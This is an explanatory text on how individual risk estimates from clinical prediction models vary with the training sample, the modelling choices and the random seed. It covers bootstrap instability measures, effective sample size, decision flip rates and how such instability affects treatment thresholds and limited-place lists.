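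6. For each patient, compare the $B$ estimates with the original one.

Developers may be tempted to shorten step 3. If they select the variables once and refit only the weights in each bootstrap sample, the results will leave out any variation in which variables get selected. The sample size in step 2 also matters, because a model built on fewer patients would be less stable than the real one. Riley and Collins accept some compromise where a developer made a choice by eye and can't easily automate it.

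Their main summary is the mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE. For one patient it is the average distance between the bootstrap estimates and the original estimate:

$$\mathrm{MAPE}_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\hat p_{bi} - \hat p_i\right|$$

Suppose a patient's original estimate is 10% and four bootstrap models give 6%, 9%, 13% and 18%. These differ from the original by 4, 1, 3 and 8 percentage points, so the patient's MAPE is 4 points. Averaging over all $n$ patients gives a single figure for the model. The word "error" is a little misleading, because a real patient's true risk is unknown. The MAPE measures how far the model's estimates move when the sample changes, so a model could have a low MAPE and still be wrong. For example, a model that gave every patient the same 7% risk would be very stable but useless for telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

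An average can also hide the patients with the least stable estimates, so Riley and Collins recommend several plots alongside it.

- **Prediction instability plot.** The horizontal axis shows each patient's original estimate and the vertical axis shows the bootstrap estimates, so each patient appears as a column of points. In a stable model the columns are short and lie close to the diagonal. A tall column at 20% means that patients with that estimate could have received a very different one.
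- **Calibration instability plot.** This overlays the calibration curves of the bootstrap models, all computed on the original patients. If the curves fan out, the released model may well be miscalibrated for new patients, even if its own curve looks excellent on the data that produced it.
- **Classification instability plot.** For each patient, the developer counts the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model, and plots this share against the original estimate. Some peak at the threshold is unavoidable. High values far from the threshold are a warning.

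Developers can also make the comparison separately for groups of patients. In one of Riley and Collins's examples, the average MAPE was 2.7 points for women and 1.7 for men. They considered the difference too small to raise immediate concern about unfairness. It may have arisen because the women had slightly higher estimates, which tend to vary more.

### Heart-attack models built on 40,830 and on 500 patients

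Riley and Collins tried the procedure on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments that has become a standard test dataset. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. A plain logistic regression with seven predictors had an average MAPE of 0.27 percentage points when built on all the patients. When it was built on only 300 of them, 21 of whom had died, the average MAPE was 3.2 points, almost half the average risk of death. For a patient with an original estimate of 50%, the bootstrap estimates ranged from 10% to 80%.

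More sophisticated methods did not make up for a lack of patients. With 752 patients, the minimum for this problem, a lasso regression had an average MAPE of 1.9 points and a random forest had one of 4.4. Setting aside some of the patients to correct the forest's calibration, a common practice, raised its average MAPE to 6.7, mainly because this left fewer patients to train the forest on. The forest's estimates were unstable even though a random forest is an ensemble that averages many trees.

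Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, used the same trial to show how this affects an individual patient's risk estimate. They built two lasso regressions with the same eight candidate predictors, one on all 40,830 patients and the other on a random 500, of whom 35 had died. They then made 10,000 bootstrap versions of each model and looked at the estimates for the same five patients.

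The model built on 500 patients was far less stable. It gave one patient a 24% risk of dying within 30 days, but the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates ran from about 8%, which is close to the trial average, to 58%, which would make the patient more likely to die than to survive. A clinician who saw only the 24% would not know how widely the estimates varied.

Riley and Collins call this an instability range for one particular way of building a model. They avoid the term "confidence interval" because the range does not give the limits within which the patient's true risk probably lies. If the method is miscalibrated, the whole range can be too high or too low.

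Some tools already display an interval. CRASH, which estimates outcomes after a brain injury, gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. Riley and colleagues are cautious about showing these intervals to patients. For most models, a hospital can't work out the interval because it doesn't have the original patient data or the bootstrap models. Riley and colleagues hope that developers will start to supply them.

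### How many similar patients an estimate rests on

A range of percentages is hard to explain to someone who has never heard of a bootstrap. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert it into a number of people. Suppose a doctor had no model but could find $N$ earlier patients exactly like the new one, and simply counted how many had the outcome. If the true risk is $p$, the variance of that proportion is $p(1-p)/N$. The effective sample size $N^*$ is the number of patients for which this variance would equal the variance of the model's estimate:

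$$N^* = \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}$$

The variance in the denominator can come from a bootstrap. For the heart-attack patient with an estimate of 24%, if the range from 8% to 58% is about four standard deviations wide, one standard deviation is 12.5 percentage points, and $N^*$ is 0.24 × 0.76 / 0.125², or about 12. This is rough because the range is lopsided. The model was trained on data from 500 people, but its estimate for this patient is about as precise as the event rate in a group of 12 similar patients.

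Thomassen and colleagues calculated effective sample sizes for five types of model, all built on the 23,034 GUSTO-I patients from the United States. On patients from other countries the AUC was 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.82 for the other four. The effective sample sizes were very different:

| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
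| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

A large dataset does not guarantee a well-supported estimate for every patient. Even with logistic regression, one patient's estimate was supported by the equivalent of only 12 similar patients. The elastic net had a lower median for this number but a much higher minimum, so a developer who cared most about the worst-served patients might prefer it.

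The maximum effective sample size, 63,125 similar patients, can exceed the 23,034 patients in the dataset because of how it is defined. Logistic regression adds up the effects of the predictors on the log-odds scale. If $v$ is the variance of a patient's total on that scale, the effective sample size $N^*$ is approximately $1/[\hat p(1-\hat p)v]$, which becomes very large as the estimated risk $\hat p$ approaches zero. The model can be this precise because it assumes that each predictor works the way the formula specifies for everybody, and so it uses the whole dataset to estimate the risk of one unusual patient. The effective sample size is therefore trustworthy only to the extent that this assumption holds.

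The random forest's median of four may look worse than it would for new patients, because Thomassen and colleagues calculated these figures for patients in the development data. A forest can come close to memorising the outcomes it was trained on, so a patient's estimate may vary widely depending on that patient's own outcome in each bootstrap sample. A new patient's outcome can't influence the model. Riley and Collins also apply their bootstrap models to the original patients, so their figures for random forests may have the same problem. Developers of flexible models would do well to repeat the calculation on patients kept out of model development entirely.

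Thomassen and colleagues also tested the bootstrap in simulations where they could work out the true effective sample size. The ordinary bootstrap was accurate for logistic regression and close for the elastic net. Its values were much too high for the random forest, which means that it underestimated the variation, and too low for the neural network. The parametric bootstrap did better. It keeps every patient's data and draws new outcomes at random from the fitted model's risks, so a patient with an estimated risk of 10% has the event in about one simulated dataset in ten. They used this version for the table above.

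Each model was tuned once and kept the same settings throughout the simulations, because repeating the tuning would have taken too long. The results therefore don't show how well either version captures variation in tuning.

One proposal for making the measure usable in a clinic is for developers to save a minimal copy of every bootstrap model and supply the copies with the main model. The software could then run all of them on each new patient's data. This would add little more than a table of weights for a regression, but a large image network would require storing and running hundreds of networks.

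### Training a network to agree with its bootstrap versions

The surest remedy for sampling variation is more patients, but for a rare disease there may not be any. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tried to make a single neural network more stable with the patients available. They first trained 200 networks on 200 bootstrap samples. They then trained the final network on the original data with an extra penalty for disagreeing with the bootstrap networks:

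$$R(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\log f_m(x_i) - \log f_\theta(x_i)\right|$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the final network's estimate for patient $i$, and $f_m(x_i)$ is the estimate from bootstrap network $m$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts compared with fitting the recorded outcomes. Each training step used $M = 100$ networks drawn at random from the 200.

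They tested the method on GUSTO-I, Framingham (a long-running study of heart disease) and SUPPORT (a study of seriously ill hospital patients). For each test patient, they measured the distance between the network's estimate and the median of the bootstrap estimates. With the penalty, the AUC hardly changed, and the average distance fell from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points in GUSTO-I, from 8.8 to 5.7 in Framingham and from 9.2 to 7.1 in SUPPORT.

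These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the penalty pulls the network towards the bootstrap networks and the test then measures how close the network is to their median. If the developer had started with other patients, the bootstrap networks would have been different, and the penalty would have pulled the network towards those instead. A direct test would run the whole procedure on several separate samples and check whether the same patient got similar estimates each time. GUSTO-I is large enough to divide this way.

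The ordinary GUSTO-I network probably differed from the bootstrap networks in some systematic way, beyond sampling variation. In that dataset, 87% of the ordinary network's estimates were far enough from the bootstrap median to count as statistically significant at the 5% level. A network that behaved like one more bootstrap network should have had about 5% on average, and the ordinary network in the simulated data had 6%. In GUSTO-I, the penalty may have corrected any such systematic difference as well as any instability.

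Averaging the 200 bootstrap networks (bagging) gave the smallest distances, though this test favours it even more strongly. Bagging also took about the same amount of computation. Matijevic and Yau prefer the penalised network because a clinician can examine how one network uses the predictors, whereas the members of the ensemble used them differently from one another. In Framingham, some ranked blood pressure as the most important predictor and others ranked it near the bottom.

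That is convenient, but Riley and Collins doubt the value of explaining an unstable model, since the explanation will be unstable too. The Framingham networks' differing results for blood pressure support this view. A single network gives only one explanation, so the user doesn't see that another sample of patients might have led to a different one.

### Different types of model, similar AUC

The table of effective sample sizes compares how much each type of model varied. Different types also gave different predictions for the same patients, and a larger sample does not necessarily remove these differences.

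*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 prediction techniques on the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices in England. One was QRISK3, which British GPs use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. The others included random forests, neural networks and several kinds of regression, some implemented in more than one software package. All 19 had an AUC of about 0.87.

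Li and colleagues then selected the patients with a QRISK3 risk between 9.5% and 10.5%. One random forest gave 95% of these patients risks between 2.9% and 9.2%, and one neural network gave 95% of them risks between 2.4% and 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, a possible threshold for treatment, 57.8% would fall below the threshold with another model. Of the patients at or below 7.5%, 13.6% would move above it.

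These ranges cover many different patients to whom QRISK3 gives similar risks, so they aren't the range for any one person. Both ranges also lie entirely below 9.5%, whereas models that disagreed with QRISK3 only by chance would give some of these patients higher risks and others lower ones.

The main reason is censoring. Many patients leave their GP practice before the ten years are up, and nobody knows whether they later had a heart attack. QRISK3 allows for this. The random forest and the neural network counted these patients as having stayed healthy, so they underestimated the risk. The AUC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on how the models rank patients by risk.

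Much of the gap in this study is therefore an error that a careful developer could avoid, so not all of it should be presented as disagreement between equally good models. Some disagreement remains, though. Among patients with nearly the same QRISK3 estimate, the forest's estimates ranged over more than six percentage points, which a uniform underestimate can't explain. When Li and colleagues removed the censored patients and repeated the comparison, the estimates changed in size but varied just as much.

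Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, studied models that predict whether a patient with a painful or swollen leg has a deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. This problem has no censoring because an ultrasound scan can confirm the clot straight away. They fitted five types of model to data from 6,087 patients, 1,146 of whom had a clot, using the same six predictors. This was far more patients than the minimum of 266 needed for a logistic regression on this problem.

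The AUC was 0.84 for ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the weights towards zero) and a neural network. It was 0.82 for a support vector machine, which separates the two groups by the widest possible gap, and 0.81 for a random forest. Clinicians use a low threshold of 2% for this diagnosis because a missed clot can kill. One patient's estimated risk was 1.1% by logistic regression, 1.2% by the neural network, 2.8% by ridge regression, 10% by the support vector machine and 0% by the random forest, so the decision would depend on the model. Another patient's was 36% by logistic regression, 37% by the neural network and 3% by the random forest. These estimates differ much more, but they would all lead to the same decision because they are above 2%.

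At the 2% threshold, the three models with an AUC of 0.84 would have performed very differently. Logistic regression detected 98% of the clots and ruled out a clot in 31% of the patients without one. Ridge regression gave everyone a risk of at least 2%, so it detected every clot but ruled out a clot in nobody. The neural network ruled out a clot in 75% of the patients without one but missed 18% of the clots.

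The random forest and the support vector machine were clearly miscalibrated, which explains part of the disagreement. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe the neural network as well calibrated, but their own figures make this doubtful at low predicted risks. About 5% of the patients whom the network put below 2% had a clot, and with good calibration fewer than 2% would have. A calibration curve drawn from 0% to 100% can easily hide an error of three percentage points, even one near the decision threshold. So checking calibration near the threshold would probably have removed some of this disagreement too.

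### 59,400 models for the same 100 women

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) compared sampling variation with the effect of developers' choices in a single experiment. They set aside 100 women with an ovarian tumour, all patients at the university hospital in Leuven, and examined how much each woman's estimated risk of cancer could vary.

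Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors, including age, tumour size and a blood marker. They then varied the method in ways that another team might have chosen. They used 33 ways of building the model (including random forests and boosted trees), six ways of defining the measurements and handling missing values, and training patients from one of three hospitals (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each of the 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 combinations on 100 random samples, giving 59,400 models, and repeated this for three sample sizes.

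For each woman, they measured the width of the range that held the middle 95% of her estimates. They also recorded the share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether her risk was at least 10%, the usual threshold for surgery by a cancer specialist. This share can't exceed 50%. The table shows averages over the 100 women.

| Training patients | Band, preferred recipe only | Band, all recipes | Minority decisions, preferred recipe only | Minority decisions, all recipes |
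|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

With the preferred recipe, only the sample of patients changed, and most of the variation disappeared as the samples grew. When all the recipes were included, having 25 times as many patients made little difference to the variation. The mean AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, both for the preferred recipe and for all the recipes together.

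However, the models behind the 39-point band varied in quality. At 10,000 patients, the AUC of the 59,400 models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some would have done more harm than good as a guide to surgery. A developer who tested them on local patients might have rejected the worst ones. The figures for all recipes also combine differences in the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital. A hospital considering buying a model from elsewhere needs to know about all three, but a developer could only address each one separately.

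The large samples were also synthetic. Barreñada and colleagues generated an artificial population of 100,000 from 1,022 real training patients from Leuven. The 4-point band shows how much estimates vary between samples from that population, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from basing the population on only 1,022 real patients.

However, every recipe used the same six predictors, and real teams would often choose different ones. A risk estimate describes the group of people who share the patient's values for the model's predictors. Adding a predictor changes that group and so can change the risk, even if the models with and without it are both perfectly accurate. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that no patient has one true risk that a good enough model would find. They still think doctors can use such models, because two models can benefit patients equally overall while disagreeing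 about a particular woman.

### Separating the seed from the sample

A bootstrap of any one of the 594 recipes would have shown only how the results vary with the patients sampled. A bootstrap can also include the developer's choices if they are automated, for example by having the software pick the best of three model types in every bootstrap sample. It still can't show how the results would vary with another team's choices or with patients from a hospital that contributed no data.

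A developer who bootstraps a neural network also has to decide whether to use the same random seed for every bootstrap sample. A fixed seed leaves out the variation that other seeds would produce on the same patients. Changing the seed each time includes that variation, but the developer then can't tell how much of the spread is due to the seed and how much to the patients sampled.

Fixing the seed may not remove its effect from the results. Summers and Dinneen found that the smallest possible change to one starting weight caused nearly as much disagreement as a new seed. Changing the training patients is a much bigger disturbance, so a bootstrap with a fixed seed probably picks up much of the same randomness, which the developer will mistake for sampling variation.

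The solution is to vary both in a grid. The developer draws $B$ bootstrap samples and trains a model on each of them with $S$ different seeds. Let $\hat p_{bs}$ be one patient's estimate from sample $b$ and seed $s$. The total variance of the estimate then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{bs}) = \mathrm{Var}_b\big(\mathrm{E}_s[\hat p_{bs}]\big) + \mathrm{E}_b\big(\mathrm{Var}_s[\hat p_{bs}]\big)$$

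The first term on the right is the sampling variation that remains after averaging over seeds, and the second is the seed sensitivity averaged over the samples. The following invented example uses one patient, three samples and two seeds.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Sample 2 | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| Sample 3 | 18% | 22% | 20% |

Within each row the two estimates differ by 4 points, so the variance due to the seed is 8, a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The row means of 10, 15 and 20 have a variance of 25. Some of that is also due to the seeds, because each mean averages only two of them, so the developer subtracts 8/2 = 4. This leaves a variance of 21 due to sampling, a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The total variance is 29, a standard deviation of 5.4 points. An ordinary bootstrap with a new seed each time would have given roughly the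 same total, but would not have separated the variance due to the seed from the variance due to sampling.

Using the same seeds in every row also shows whether one seed consistently raises or lowers the estimate. In the example, seed 1 gives the lower estimate in two rows and the higher estimate in the third, so its effect is not consistent. There is little reason to expect a consistent effect for a neural network, because the same seed shuffles different patients in each sample.

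The grid needs only two seeds per bootstrap sample. With 200 samples, that means 400 training runs instead of 200, and the 200 pairs together give a good estimate of the variance due to the seed. This estimate also doesn't rely on a single dataset. Miller and Blume measured the two effects in separate experiments, so their figure for the seed came from one set of 500 patients, and another 500 might have given a different figure. For very large networks, even 200 runs may be impractical, and the developer would have to use fewer samples.

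Separating the variance due to the seed from the variance due to the patients sampled is useful because they have different remedies. In the example, averaging ten networks trained on the same patients with different seeds would reduce the standard deviation due to the seed from 2.8 points to 0.9. The total standard deviation would fall only from 5.4 points to 4.7, and the developer would need more patients to reduce it much further.

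## When a shifting risk estimate changes a patient's treatment

A spread of five percentage points in a patient's risk estimates can decide whether the patient has an operation, but only if the estimates fall on both sides of the decision threshold. Of the two patients described from the deep vein thrombosis study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, the choice of model affected care only for the one whose estimates differed less.

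A developer therefore has to measure the instability of the risk estimate and of the treatment decision separately. Miller and Blume propose a measure for each and tried both measures on simulated patients and on data from the GUSTO-I heart-attack trial.

### Two measures for one patient

Suppose a developer trains $B$ versions of a model, and version $b$ gives patient $i$ the estimate $\hat p_{ib}$. The empirical prediction interval width (ePIW) is the width of the band that holds the middle 95% of the patient's estimates:

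$$\mathrm{ePIW}_i = Q_{0.975}(\hat p_{i1},\dots,\hat p_{iB}) - Q_{0.025}(\hat p_{i1},\dots,\hat p_{iB})$$

Here $Q_{0.975}$ is the value that 97.5% of the estimates fall below.

The empirical decision flip rate (eDFR) ignores the size of the estimates and looks only at the decisions. If $k$ of the $B$ runs put the patient at or above the threshold, each of those $k$ runs disagrees with each of the other $B-k$. The flip rate is the share of all pairs of runs that disagree:

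$$\mathrm{eDFR}_i = \frac{2k(B-k)}{B(B-1)}$$

Here are three invented patients, each with estimates from ten runs and a threshold of 10%.

| Patient | Estimates (%) | Lowest to highest | Runs recommending treatment | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 14 | 8 points | 3 | 0.47 |
| B | 26, 27, 27, 28, 28, 29, 29, 31, 32, 34 | 8 points | 10 | 0 |
| C | 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 | 0.7 points | 5 | 0.56 |

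For patient A, the formula gives 2 × 3 × 7 / (10 × 9) = 42/90, or 0.47. Patient B's estimates are just as spread out, but every run leads to a recommendation to treat. Patient C's estimates hardly vary, but they have the highest flip rate of the three.

A flip rate of 0.47 is close to the maximum. If a share $q$ of all possible runs would recommend treatment, two runs picked at random disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which peaks at 0.5 when the runs are evenly split and the decision is a coin toss. (With few runs the peak is slightly higher, 0.56 for ten runs and 0.505 for 100.) When few runs dissent, the flip rate is about twice the share that do. If 5% of runs disagree with the rest, it is just under 0.10.

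This measure was used before it was applied to medicine. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) use one minus the flip rate, which they call self-consistency. They trained 100 logistic regressions on different subsamples of a criminal reoffending dataset. All 100 models made the same prediction for one person, but they split evenly on another. With random forests, the predictions for nearly a quarter of the people in the test set were split almost evenly.

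*Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* (2025) uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of predictions whose decision changes across training runs. By this definition, a patient for whom one of 100 runs gives a different decision counts as much as a patient for whom 50 do, and the rate grows with the number of runs. If 2% of runs would recommend treatment for a patient, the chance of seeing any disagreement is 18% with ten runs and 87% with 100, whereas the pairwise flip rate is about 0.04 on average in both cases.

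The pairwise rate is also limited because it treats all runs alike, while a hospital has only the released model. If the released model is one of the seven that advise against treating patient A, three of the other nine runs disagree with it, but seven disagree if it is one of the three that recommend treatment. Riley and Collins's classification instability plot does make this comparison with the original model.

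### One hundred versions of five models

In Miller and Blume's simulation, about half of the patients had the outcome, and the decision threshold was a risk of about 53%. They compared five models: logistic regression with a deterministic solver, the same regression fitted in random batches, a regression with polynomial terms, and neural networks with one and two hidden layers. They trained each model 100 times under four conditions. The training set had either 500 or 5,000 patients, and for each run they either drew new patients or kept the same patients and changed only the random seed. They then applied every trained model to the same 10,000 test patients.

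With 500 new patients per run, the models had similar mean accuracy, at 73.4% for the deterministic logistic regression and 73.0% for the two-layer network. Accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between runs. The next table shows the results for individual patients in those runs.

| True risk | Width, logistic regression | Flip rate, logistic regression | Width, two-layer network | Flip rate, two-layer network |
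|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 18 points | 0.00 | 32 points | 0.00 |
| 20–30% | 22 points | 0.00 | 41 points | 0.02 |
| 30–40% | 25 points | 0.03 | 47 points | 0.13 |
| 40–50% | 26 points | 0.30 | 49 points | 0.40 |
| 50–60% | 26 points | 0.31 | 49 points | 0.40 |
| 60–70% | 25 points | 0.03 | 45 points | 0.12 |

The width changes slowly from row to row, but the flip rate drops steeply on either side of the threshold. For patients with a true risk of 20% to 30%, the networks' estimates spread over 41 points, but only 2% of pairs of networks led to different treatment decisions. Near the threshold, 40% of pairs did. For a single patient, a flip rate of 40% means that about 28 of every 100 runs lead to one decision and 72 to the other.

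The spread of risk estimates was about half as wide for logistic regression as for the network, but the flip rate near the threshold was still three quarters as high. This is expected, because any spread centred exactly on the threshold gives a flip rate of about 0.5, however narrow it is. A more stable model mainly narrows the range of patients whose treatment decisions are in doubt. At a true risk of 30% to 40%, the flip rate was 0.03 for the regression and 0.13 for the network. With 5,000 training patients, the flip rate in this risk range was 0.001 or less for both models.

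### Is the seed as important as the patients?

Miller and Blume's claim that the two effects are comparable for neural networks seemed overstated for the two-layer network trained on 500 patients. Their appendix has the data to check the other models and the larger sample. These are the interval widths, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%.

| Model | 500 patients, resampled | 500 patients, seed only | 5,000 patients, resampled | 5,000 patients, seed only |
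|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression, polynomial terms | 40.7 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

The claim is about the runs with 500 patients, where it is weakest. For both networks, the seed band was only 28% as wide as the resampling band. If the widths are proportional to standard deviations, the variance due to the seed was about 8% of the variance under resampling.

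The claim is better supported with 5,000 patients, where the seed band was 54% as wide as the resampling band for the smaller network and 60% for the larger. Sampling variation usually shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so ten times as many patients should divide the width by about 3.2. The two-layer network's resampling band narrowed by about that factor, from 49.1 points to 15.4, but its seed band narrowed only from 13.7 to 9.3. A developer with a large dataset should therefore expect the seed to account for a larger share of the remaining variation, though two sample sizes in one simulation can't show how far the trend continues.

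The two effects were closest in size for logistic regression fitted in random batches, at 10.5 and 11.4 points with 5,000 patients. This case is also the easiest to fix, by changing the solver.

Changing the seed affected decisions less than estimates. For the two-layer network and the same group of patients, the flip rate with 500 training patients was 0.40 under resampling and 0.06 when only the seed changed. With 5,000, the rates were 0.16 and 0.07. The flip rate from changing the seed rose slightly with more data, even though the band became a third narrower.

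A likely explanation is that all the seed-only runs were trained on the same sample of patients. A sample of 500 can bias every run in the same direction, so a patient whose true risk is just below the threshold may get estimates well above it each time. Changing the seed then rarely moves the estimate below the threshold. A low flip rate across seeds can therefore reflect an error common to all the runs, which only resampling the patients would reveal.

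### Wide intervals that left the decision alone

Miller and Blume repeated the experiment on GUSTO-I with a decision threshold of about 7% and plotted the results against the estimated risk instead of the true risk. The networks again varied more than logistic regression. But the widest intervals were for high-risk patients well above the threshold, and the decision often stayed the same across the interval.

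This is partly because logistic regression and most neural networks calculate a score on the log-odds scale and then convert it to a probability. The same change in score moves a probability near 7% much less than one near 30% or 50%. If retraining moves every patient's score up or down by 0.5, an estimate of 7% ranges from 4.4% to 11.0%, while an estimate of 30% ranges from 21% to 41%. The second interval is three times as wide, but with a treatment threshold of 7%, only the first patient's treatment could change. In the simulation, the threshold was near the middle of the scale, where estimates move most, so wide intervals and changed decisions occurred in the same patients.

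Riley and colleagues describe a patient whose estimated risk was 24%, with a bootstrap range from about 8% to 58%. At a threshold of 7%, nearly all the bootstrap models would lead to the same decision, but at 20%, many of them would disagree. The flip rate therefore depends on the threshold, and a developer's figure may not apply in a hospital that uses a different threshold.

Miller and Blume add that a wide interval can undermine a clinician's confidence in the model even when the classification is stable. The estimate may also have other uses. A doctor might use it to tell a heart-attack patient's family what to expect, and would tell them something very different if it were 8% rather than 58%.

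### A biopsy at 5.1% but not at 4.7%

The flip rate counts every changed decision equally, but some changes matter more than others. In the prostate cancer example from *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a doctor with a 10% risk threshold for biopsy considers missing a high-grade cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

This gives a way to price a wrong decision. Let the threshold be $t$ and count the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as 1, so that the harm of a missed cancer is $(1-t)/t$. For a patient whose true risk is $p$, the expected benefit of a biopsy is

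$$p\cdot\frac{1-t}{t} - (1-p) = \frac{p-t}{t}$$

With a threshold of 10%, having a biopsy and not having one are equally good for a patient whose true risk is 10%. For a patient with a true risk of 11%, the expected net benefit of a biopsy is equivalent to avoiding 0.1 unnecessary biopsies, and for a patient with a true risk of 30%, it is equivalent to avoiding 2. Patient C in the first table has the highest flip rate, but if the estimates near 10% are about right, the choice makes little difference. A patient with the same flip rate whose estimates range from 2% to 40% may have a true risk far from 10%, so the wrong decision could do more harm. The interval width helps to distinguish these two patients.

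Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. A fitted logistic regression estimates his risk at 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. His estimates from bootstrap models have a mean of 4.7% and a median of 4.3%, both below his threshold. They recommend using the mean, which they consider more accurate because it accounts for the model's uncertainty.

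The mean is the natural choice because the expected benefit in the formula is linear in $p$. If the distribution represents the man's plausible risks, only its average affects which option is better. His expected benefit from a biopsy is 0.02 at a risk of 5.1% and −0.06 at 4.7%, so the recommendation changes, but neither option is much better than the other.

It is less clear whether 4.7% is more accurate than 5.1%. Riley and colleagues say that such reversals are most likely near the threshold and when the distribution is heavily skewed. Here, though, the skew pulls the mean up, from the median of 4.3% to 4.7%. The mean is below 5.1% because most of the bootstrap models gave the man a lower estimate than the original model did. This could be a sign that the fitting method tends to underestimate his risk. The standard bootstrap correction for bias would then raise the original estimate by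 the same 0.4 points, to 5.5%, and he would have the biopsy. The example is good evidence that a decision near the threshold can depend on how the developer summarises the uncertainty, but weaker evidence for any particular summary.

Averaging can also make an ensemble's decision differ from a majority vote of its members. Patient A's ten estimates average 9.1%, which is below the treatment threshold, as are seven of the individual estimates. If the highest estimate were 30% instead of 14%, the average would be 10.7%, and the ensemble would recommend treatment even though seven of the ten estimates would still be below the threshold.

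The spread may not affect which option is better today, but it can show whether to wait for more information. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might seek more information before acting if 60% of a patient's distribution lies below the threshold and 40% above. The decision also depends on the patient. In their example, the estimated cancer risk is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might consider the whole range low enough to forgo a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the upper end and ask for more tests.

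### When the number of places is fixed

All these decisions depend on whether a patient's estimate is above or below a fixed number. But the cut-off on a care manager's list is a rank, so whether a patient makes it also depends on other patients' estimates.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, describes an example of each kind. Most health services prescribe statins according to a standard policy on heart-disease risk. The drugs are plentiful, so treating one patient doesn't prevent another from getting them. Advance care planning, a conversation about the wishes of a patient who may be near the end of life, takes staff time. A hospital that uses a model to choose patients for these conversations may not have enough staff to reach everyone it selects.

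If there are $K$ places, training run $b$ selects patient $i$ when

$$\hat p_{ib} \ge \tau_b$$

where $\tau_b$ is the $K$-th highest estimate in that run. The cut-off therefore moves each time the developer retrains the model. In the following invented example, three runs give estimates for five patients. One service has two places, and another contacts everybody at or above 15%.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
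|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 31% | 16% |
| Ben | 22% | 22% | 12% |
| Cara | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Dev | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Eve | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| **Two places** | Ana, Ben | Ana, Cara | Ana, Ben |
| **Threshold of 15%** | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana |

Ben's estimate is 22% in runs 1 and 2, but he loses his place in run 2 because Cara's estimate has risen. The spread of Ben's own estimates could not reveal this, which is why Lopez-Martinez and colleagues compared whole lists. In run 3, all the estimates are about half as high as in run 1. The service with two places contacts the same people as in run 1, but the service with a threshold drops Ben and Cara. Retraining therefore disrupts threshold decisions when it shifts everyone's estimates together, and lists when it changes the order of the patients.

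A developer can calculate flip rates for a list by counting a patient as selected when the estimate is among the top $K$, but averaging over all patients would understate how much the list changes. Suppose two runs each pick ten patients out of 1,000 and have seven in common. The decision differs for only six patients, or 0.6% of the total, even though the second run replaced 30% of the list. The same problem occurs with a threshold that few patients reach.

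A changed decision also affects patients differently when places are limited. A patient at the decision threshold loses almost nothing whether treated or not, but the last patient on a short list may have a risk far above the level at which the service stops being worthwhile. A patient who drops off the list then loses a real benefit, and the patient who takes the place gains one. If their true risks are equal, the total benefit is the same, so a manager who looks only at the total would see no harm in a list that changes with the random seed, though the patient who misses the call has more reason to object.

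Many services combine a threshold with a limit on how many patients they can see. For advance care planning at Stanford, a conversation with a patient the model correctly identified would save about $8,400, and one with a patient who didn't need it would cost about $3,300. The break-even point is 3,300 / (3,300 + 8,400), or a 28% chance that the patient needs the conversation. Staff could see everyone above that level on a quiet day but would have to choose among them on a busy one, so the same patient with the same estimate might get the conversation on one day and miss it on another.

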